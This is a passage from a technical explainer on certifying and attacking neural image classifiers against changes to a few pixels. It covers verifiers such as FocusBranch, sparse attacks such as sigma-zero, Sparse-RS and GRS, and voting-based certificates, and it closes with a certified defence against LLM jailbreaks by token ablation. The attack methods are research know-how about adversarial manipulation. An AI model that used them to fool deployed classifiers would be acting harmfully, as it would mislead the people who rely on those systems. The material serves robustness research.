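But a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the two regions differ at their corners. The L1-like region lets the attacker use the whole budget on one pixel, so at a budget of two, a black pixel could rise to 2, twice the value of white. The part of the region where one pixel exceeds its normal range is a half-size copy of the whole. With 784 pixels, that part has 1/2^784 of the volume, yet it contains the point where the function is lowest.

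The L1-like region can give a worse bound than the full box, despite being far smaller. In an example network from the same paper, three inputs can lower a neuron's weighted sum by 11.55, 3 and 1.4. With a budget of two changed inputs, the hull allows a total decrease of 14.55, the box 15.95 and the L1-like region 23.1.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the regions on three networks, using 500 random blocks of each size, up to 200 pixels. The L0 bound proved at least as many blocks safe as the box bound in every setting, and its advantage was largest for large blocks and small budgets. The box bound did better than the L1-like bound at budgets above four.

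### The bound alone and inside a search

The L0 bound is sound but incomplete, so an image it fails to verify may still be safe. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound alone, with a budget of one, on images that the exact verifier Calzone had already proved safe. On a fully connected MNIST network, it verified 94 of 97 images. On four convolutional MNIST networks, it verified 136 of 376, including none on the largest network. On the three networks for clothing images and colour photographs, it verified none of 219.

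The bound for the final linear function is exact, so the imprecision comes from the lines that replace the neurons. These lines have to hold for every permitted change at once. One neuron might reach its upper limit when a pixel in the top left corner changes, and another when a pixel in the bottom right changes. If only one pixel may change, these two changes can't happen together, but both neurons still get wide limits and loose lines. These errors grow from layer to layer.

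Software can also implement a sound method incorrectly. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues' library, marked some images as safe even though they had known adversarial examples within the budget. The library's L0 step assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, but some of the test networks take inputs on a different scale.

Branch-and-bound can turn a sound bound into a complete method, because smaller parts of the region give narrower limits and tighter lines. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses linear bounds this way and computes many of them in parallel. For L0 checks, the search can split by pixel position.

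CoVerD replaces the box bound for each block with the L0 bound, so it only has to prove a block safe against changes to any t of its pixels. In the earlier example, where the margin is 1 and each pixel can lower it by 0.05, every block of 20 pixels fails under the box bound. Under the L0 bound with t = 4, the margin falls by at most 0.2, however large the block is. Real networks aren't linear, so blocks still fail when they are large enough, but CoVerD can use larger blocks and needs fewer of them.

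The resulting speed-ups range from 1.24 to 7.07 times, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured them at the largest budget previously tested on each network, using eight A100 GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. For one MNIST image at a budget of four, the time fell from about 24 minutes to 3.4 minutes. For another image, at a budget of five, the new version took about 73 minutes, while the original CoVerD ran out of time in all three attempts. The speed-ups exclude images like this one, so they understate the gain. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on checks that both versions finished within minutes.

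### Focus sets and levels

Even with the better bound, CoVerD requires every set of t changed pixels to lie inside one block. FocusBranch relaxes this requirement. Each node of its search has a focus set S and a level q, and covers every change in which at most t − q of the changed pixels lie outside S. If the attacker changes t pixels, at least q of them must be in S, while the others can be anywhere in the image.

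At a budget of five, for example, a node whose focus set is a single pixel and whose level is 1 covers every way to change that pixel and up to four others. In an MNIST image, a single positive bound on this node settles about 1.55 × 10^10 sets of five pixels. At level t, all changed pixels must lie in the focus set, so the node is the same as a block in the improved version of CoVerD.

To bound a node, FocusBranch adds the q largest decreases inside S to the t − q largest among all the remaining pixels. In the earlier example, the decreases were 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Suppose the budget t is 2, the level q is 1 and the focus set S is the last three pixels. The largest decrease in S is 2 and the largest among the remaining pixels is 5, so the function can fall by at most 7. Over the whole region it could fall by 8, but that requires changing the first two pixels, and neither is in S.

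This choice is always the worst case. Any choice that uses the full budget has at least q pixels in S, and swapping q of them for the q most damaging pixels in S never reduces the total. The node's restriction is then met, so the other t − q pixels can be the most damaging ones remaining anywhere. FocusBranch applies the same rule when it computes the limits of the hidden neurons, which also makes the lines tighter.

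When a node's bound isn't positive, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than q pixels, it splits the set with a covering design for groups of q pixels. The level stays the same. At level 2, for example, the focus set {1,3,7,8} splits into {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}.
- If the focus set has exactly q pixels, it adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. There is one new node for every pixel outside the focus set.

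A node with exactly t pixels at level t can't split further, so a mixed-integer program settles it.

The three-input network from earlier shows how splitting helps. Suppose its margin starts at 1.2 instead of 1.7. The network is still safe at a budget of two, since the true minimum is 0.2, but the L0 bound is now 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. FocusBranch can split the region into three nodes at level 1, one for each input.

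In the node for x₁, at most one of x₂ and x₃ may change. The second neuron's weighted sum, x₂ + x₃ − 1, then never exceeds 0, so h₂ is always 0 and needs no upper line. The bound becomes 1.2 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at least 0.2, so the node is safe. The node for x₃ is safe by symmetry.

The node for x₂ fails because its bound is still −0.3. Its two successors are the pairs {1,2} and {2,3}, but the safe nodes for x₁ and x₃ already cover them. FocusBranch discards any such successor if it contains a focus set that was safe at the previous level. It therefore proves the network safe with four bounds and no mixed-integer program. Checking the three pairs separately would be quicker here, but in an MNIST image each safe single-pixel node covers 783 pairs.

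### Choosing where to start

FocusBranch can start at any level from 0 to t. At level 0, it bounds the whole region at once and then adds pixels one at a time. When it starts at level t, it works like the improved CoVerD. Low levels have few nodes, but each node covers many possible changes and is harder to prove safe.

For each possible starting level, the planner samples focus sets and plans how to split them, as Calzone does for blocks. It then adds the expected time for the later levels and picks the plan with the lowest total expected time.

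To estimate the number of nodes at a later level q, it uses

C(n,q) × (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of nodes that are safe one level below. For pairs, this would be exact if the two single-pixel nodes failed independently. With 784 pixels and p = 0.99, about 31 of the 306,936 pairs would remain. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is inaccurate but found that it works in practice. A wrong estimate affects only the running time, although the program gives up in advance if it expects a check to take more than twice the time limit.

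A low starting level usually works better for fully connected networks but almost never for convolutional ones. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so a few pixels account for most of its possible change. If a node leaves the position of even one pixel unspecified, that pixel can be the most damaging one in the patch. At a budget of five, FocusBranch started at the highest level for 273 of the 274 images it verified on convolutional networks.

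### Tests on thirteen networks

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks of 384 to 34,688 neurons, using a server with a 48-core processor and four H100 graphics processors. Each check had a 30-minute limit, or an hour for the largest network. They removed images with known adversarial examples, most of which they had found with the σ-zero attack, leaving 3,189 candidate cases. FocusBranch verified 2,799 of these (87.8%) in an average of 68 seconds each.

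| Budget | Candidate cases | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

The remaining 390 cases ran out of time, so they may or may not be safe. The shares would be lower if they included the images removed at the start. For example, on one clothing-image network at a budget of six, 39 of the 86 correctly classified images had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch verified 4 of the other 47 and left 43 undecided.

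At a budget of five, FocusBranch verified far more images than either version of CoVerD on the same server:

| Verifier | Fully connected (421 cases) | Convolutional (319 cases) | All (740 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |
| CoVerD with the L0 bound | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The time limit puts CoVerD at a disadvantage, because its own tests allowed five hours on eight graphics processors. FocusBranch also benefits from batching, which bounds hundreds or thousands of nodes at once and is separate from its algorithm. Deng and colleagues therefore ran further tests, mostly at budgets of five and six, on one graphics processor without batching. FocusBranch verified 292 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the improved CoVerD. On convolutional networks it verified 140, compared with 155, so its lead on those networks in the batched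 tests comes mainly from batching.

Both ways of splitting help on fully connected networks. On one such network, with a budget of five, the full program verified 61 of 70 images. It verified 49 when it could only add pixels one at a time, and 56 when it could only cover focus sets with smaller ones.

Training also affects the results. Five of the six fully connected networks were specially trained to resist L0 attacks, which generally makes them easier to verify. One of the five is a retrained version of the sixth. At a budget of six, FocusBranch verified 29 of 60 cases on the retrained version and 13 of 59 on the original.

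In Appendix H.4, Deng and colleagues compare FocusBranch with a single mixed-integer program that encodes the whole budget. On fully connected networks, over the four budgets, the program verified 1,245 of 1,817 cases, slightly more than the improved CoVerD (1,235) but fewer than FocusBranch (1,599). On the cases each verified, the program took 58.7 seconds on average and FocusBranch took 44.6. The program failed on every convolutional case.

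FocusBranch called the mixed-integer solver in only 7.4% of the cases it verified and settled the others using bounds alone.

The evidence for colour images is limited. Deng and colleagues used only ten CIFAR-10 photographs, one network and a budget of three pixels (nine colour values). Five images remained as candidates, and FocusBranch verified four of them. The improved CoVerD verified three, but on different hardware, so the times aren't comparable.

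### What remains exponential

If every bound fails, FocusBranch has to solve a mixed-integer program for every set of t pixels. For an MNIST image at a budget of five pixels, this means solving 2.4 × 10^12 programs, in addition to computing all the bounds that failed. Each program can take time exponential in the number of neurons that may switch. Raising the budget from five to six multiplies the number of sets by about 130.

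Linear bounds can fail even on small problems. The hitting-set network with four inputs and one set for each pair starts with g = 6, and its label changes when g falls to 1/2. Each input belongs to three sets, so the linear bound subtracts 3 for each of two changed inputs and reaches 0, below that threshold. But g can't fall below 1, because the two inputs share a set and can remove it only once. No choice of slopes for the lower lines avoids this double counting, so the program has to split the region.

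On larger hitting-set networks, the earlier limit under the Exponential Time Hypothesis applies to FocusBranch too, whatever rule it uses to split nodes.

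## What attacks, sampling and smoothed classifiers can and cannot establish

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on small images, and it still left more than a tenth of the candidate cases undecided when up to five pixels could change. For larger photographs and networks, the practical alternatives are attacks, random sampling and smoothed classifiers, which decide by vote. These usually take a few seconds or less per image, but they support different claims.

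| Method | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Changes the label by altering c pixels | The maximum safe radius is at most c − 1 |
| Attack | Finds no label change | No limit on the radius |
| Random trials | N trials without a label change | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/N of random changes alter the label |
| Voting classifier | The winning label leads by enough votes | No change within the budget alters the vote |

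The last row applies only to the voting classifier, and the vote often requires thousands of network runs.

### How attacks search

In σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues replace the number of changed inputs with the sum of

δ² / (δ² + σ)

over all inputs, where δ is the change to an input and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum is therefore close to the true count when the changes are large, but it also has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

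The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of inputs, plus a penalty that is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. It therefore searches first for any change that alters the label, and then tries to reduce the number of inputs changed. The smooth sum alone leaves tiny changes in all the inputs, so after each step σ-zero cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise, and it keeps the sparsest adversarial example found.

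With 1,000 steps on an A100 graphics processor, σ-zero took 0.3 seconds per MNIST image, 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 to 5.7 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The attack closest to it in sparsity took about three to four minutes per ImageNet photograph. With no limit on the number of changes, σ-zero changed the label of every image in these tests, so it always produced an upper bound on the radius.

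*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. It starts by picking t random pixels and setting each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At every step, it swaps some of these pixels for others with random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. With 150 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, it fooled a VGG-16 network on every image, after 171 network runs on average. With 50 pixels, it left 1.8% of images correctly classified, while the best gradient-based attack under the same limit left 13%.

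Such a simple search works because it can build on partial progress. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with an idealized image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and at least ten of those must be helpful for the attack to succeed. An attack that picks sets of 20 blindly succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. If each helpful pixel lowers the margin a little, a search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

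The same paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which combines the two approaches. GRS uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap and whether to set each colour value to 0 or 1, but keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. When every swap was kept, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 0.14 to 0.17 seconds per image on one graphics processor. The standard set of attacks, sparse-AutoAttack, consists of Sparse-RS and two versions of Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD. It took 0.53 to 0.70 seconds per image when all three attacks ran on every image.

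### When an attack fails

A failed attack doesn't show whether the network is robust or the search was poor. Training can produce a network that resists only one attack. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a single step of Sparse-PGD. The network then classified 90.4% of images correctly after the same one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images. After sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels, it classified none correctly. The one-step attack had picked poor pixel positions, so the network never saw strong attacks during training.

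Stronger training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhong and Liu had already trained two networks, sAT and sTRADES, on images from a 20-step version of their attack. The table shows the share of images that each network still classified correctly after different 20-pixel attacks, as reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
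| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

The first two attacks alone would have made sAT look more than twice as robust as it is. On both networks, the pixels ranked most damaging by gradient tend to be the less damaging ones, so an attack that relies on this ranking tends to pick the wrong pixels. Every figure in the table is an upper limit on the share of images that are safe. The combined attacks broke images that GRS alone had missed, so a better attack may well lower the figures again.

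More computing time doesn't always help an attack find a label change. In an earlier example, a network's label changes only when one pixel lies between 0.24 and 0.26. Sparse-RS tries only 0 and 1 for each pixel, so it would never find this change, however long it ran. Another earlier network changes its label only when five particular inputs all rise together. Its score stays flat until then, so a search that keeps only improvements can't build up the change step by step.

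### Current results for trained networks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, is the main way to make an ordinary classifier harder to attack. Zhong and Liu found that a CIFAR-10 network trained without it, with 93.9% clean accuracy, classified no images correctly after sparse-AutoAttack with a 20-pixel budget. Training against attacks that make small changes to every pixel helped little. The four networks they tested with this training had clean accuracies from 84.6% to 92.4% but classified between 5.3% and 6.7% of images correctly under attack.

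Zhong and colleagues report these results for training against sparse attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | After attacks on 20 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with soft labels and added noise | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| One-step version of the same | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

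TRADES, the method behind sTRADES, trains the network to give similar predictions for an image with and without the attack. Soft labels spread some probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one. This smooths the training loss and prevents the collapse seen with one-step training.

The 2026 tests of GRS included sAT and sTRADES but not the networks in the last two rows, so the figures in those rows come from the older set of attacks. On ImageNet, GRS was allowed to change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. Under this attack, a standard ResNet-50 classified 3.3% of images correctly, three convolutional networks trained to resist attacks that can change every pixel classified between 4.0% and 7.7% correctly, and a transformer trained the same way classified 26.4% correctly.

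### What random trials can bound

A tester can also repeatedly change t random pixels to random values and count how often the label changes. If a share p of such changes alters the label, the chance of seeing no label change in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. When p is 3/N, this is about e^−3, or 5%. After N trials without a label change, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. With 3,000 trials, this bound is about one in a thousand.

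The number of trials needed for this bound doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network. The bound may be all a user needs for accidental faults, such as dead pixels in a camera, if the trials resemble the real faults, but an attacker doesn't choose pixels at random.

An MNIST image has 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels. If exactly one of them allows an attack, a randomly chosen set has a probability of about 4 × 10^−13 of being that one. Testing 3,000 random sets gives about one chance in 800 million of including it, and testing a million gives one in 2.4 million. A 95% chance requires about 7.3 × 10^12 random trials, three times as many as testing every set once.

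Even this assumes that a tester who tries the bad set of five pixels will always detect it. In practice, the tester also has to choose a value for each pixel. If only one of the 32 combinations of black and white changes the label, choosing at random takes 32 times as many trials.

### Voting on mostly hidden images

Sampling is much more useful when the classifier itself is an average. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, build such a classifier from many copies of the input, each showing k randomly chosen pixels and hiding the rest. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the classifier returns the most common label. Each grey value s enters the network as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which keeps hidden pixels distinct from black ones.

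A changed pixel can affect the vote only through the copies that show it. There are C(n,k) ways to choose the visible pixels, and C(n−t,k) of them avoid all t changed pixels. Those copies are identical before and after the attack, so their labels are too. The share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(n−t,k) / C(n,k).

In the worst case, the attacker controls the labels of all these copies, so each label's share of the vote can rise or fall by at most Δ. If the winning label has more than 1/2 + Δ of the votes, it keeps a majority after any change to t pixels.

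For example, if an image has five pixels and each copy shows two of them, there are ten copies. Changing one pixel affects the four copies that show it, so Δ is 0.4. A label with all ten votes keeps at least six and still wins. A label with nine votes might keep only five, so the rule doesn't certify it.

For an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels and a budget of eight, the share of unaffected copies is

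739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622.

Each factor is the chance that one more changed pixel is hidden, given that the earlier ones are hidden. Δ is therefore about 0.378, so a vote share above about 0.878 certifies the image against every change of up to eight pixels.

Levine and Feizi give a second rule, which compares the winner with the runner-up. Since the winner's share can fall by Δ and the runner-up's can rise by Δ, a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. With shares of 0.80 and 0.03, the lead is 0.77, which exceeds 2 × 0.378, so this rule certifies an image that the first rule doesn't. However, the program has to estimate the shares of all labels at once, which adds sampling error when there are many labels.

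### Why the cost is no longer exponential

Counting the full vote is infeasible, because there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784. But a vote share can be estimated from a random sample of copies. A lower bound within about 0.01 of the observed share, at 95% confidence, takes at most about 15,000 network runs. This limit is the same for an image of 784 pixels as for one of 50,176, although each run takes longer on the larger image.

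Δ is the same for every set of t pixels, so one estimate of the vote share covers all 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five, and the sample doesn't have to include the attacker's pixels. In the earlier random trials, by contrast, a single rare set could decide the answer. The method is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the exact radius of arbitrary networks, because it gives only a lower bound for a classifier that limits each pixel's influence by design.

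The design also limits the budget that can be certified. Under the majority rule, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a budget of t once Δ reaches 1/2, which happens when t is roughly 0.69 × n/k. With 45 visible pixels, the largest certifiable budget on MNIST is 11. Showing fewer pixels raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. With five visible pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier correctly classified only 32% of the MNIST test images. With 100, it correctly classified 98.8%, but the median certified budget was only 4.

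Their best settings gave these results:

| Images | Pixels shown | Accuracy of one ordinary network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The median is taken over all test images, with misclassified ones placed below every certified budget. At least half of the MNIST test images are therefore classified correctly and have a certificate for eight or more pixels.

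### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network trained on the same images. The voting classifier's label for an image might be certified against changes to up to eight pixels, even though changing one pixel alters the ordinary network's label. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy the voting classifier and accept its lower accuracy.

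A smoothed classifier also takes far more computation per prediction. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies of each image to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. Because both steps rely on samples, the classifier sometimes abstains when the vote is close, and a certificate can be wrong. Levine and Feizi allowed a 5% chance of error per image, so on average up to 500 of 10,000 certificates could be invalid. Lowering that chance to 0.1% and using about ten times as many copies did not change the median budgets on MNIST and ImageNet.

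An image may be safe well beyond its certified budget. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier on 275 images, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, while the certified median was 8. The same attack had to change a median of only 9 pixels against an ordinary network. Attacks give only upper bounds, so the true median for Levine and Feizi's classifier could be anywhere from 8 to 31.

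A deployed system may receive images that an attacker has already altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says the usual procedure is to compute the certificate for the received image and abstain if certification fails. This works for L0 because the distance between two images is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certificate for eight pixels and the attacker changed at most eight, the classifier gives the original image the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the original too.

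### Votes without sampling

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) removes the randomness by dividing the pixels among separate networks. For CIFAR-10 it uses 115 small networks, each receiving about nine of the 1,024 pixels, spread evenly across the image. Every pixel goes to exactly one network, so changing it can alter at most one vote.

An altered vote can move from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe against a number of changes equal to half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If 70 networks vote for "cat", 43 for "dog" and 2 for other labels, the lead is 27 and the certified budget is 13. After 13 changes, "cat" still has at least 57 votes and "dog" has at most 56.

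A run-off makes better use of the votes for other labels. The first round picks the two leading labels, and in the second every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. An attacker has to push the winner out of the top two or make it lose the second round. The certified budget is one less than the smallest number of changes that could do either. On CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the median from 11 pixels to 13.

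Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with a version of randomised ablation that uses a tighter analysis by Jia and co-authors and 100,000 copies per image.

| | Images | Median certified budget | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised ablation | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.7% | 5.4 s |
| Separate networks | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 62.4% | 0.007 s |
| Randomised ablation | MNIST | 10 | 93.1% | 0.68 s |
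| Separate networks | MNIST | 12 | 87.2% | 0.003 s |

Tuning the method for a median of 10 instead raised its accuracy to 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST. Certification is fast because each small network runs only once, but training all of them took about ten times as long as training one ablation model. The guarantee also covers an attacker who alters the same pixels throughout the training images, because each pixel still reaches only one network.

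The certificate is simple to compute because no two networks share a pixel. If they did, one change could alter several votes, and the attacker would look for the few pixels that affect the most networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the largest valid budget is NP-hard in general when networks share pixels. Tree ensembles are easy to check for the same reason when no two trees share an input.

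### Certificates for patches and prompts

Some newer certificates reach higher accuracy by restricting where the changes can be. *CertMask* (2025) defends against one connected patch that covers 2% of the image. With a vision transformer, it had 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 75.5% robust accuracy. In a 224 by 224 photograph, such a patch contains about 1,000 pixels, far more than the voting methods above can certify. But a square patch has only about 37,000 possible positions, vastly fewer than the number of ways to choose 1,000 scattered pixels.

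Patch certificates can depend heavily on the assumed patch shape. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, one patch defence certified between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on the rectangle's proportions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method certified 41.6% of images against changes to any 24 pixels, adjacent or not.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the ablation argument to prompts for language models. Its method hides random tokens (words or parts of words) by setting the model's attention to them to zero, so they can't affect the output. If an attacker replaces r of the N tokens that may be hidden, and each copy of the prompt keeps k of them, the share of unaffected copies is C(N−r,k) / C(N,k), as for pixels. With 100 tokens, 10 kept and 5 replaced, 58% of the copies are unaffected.
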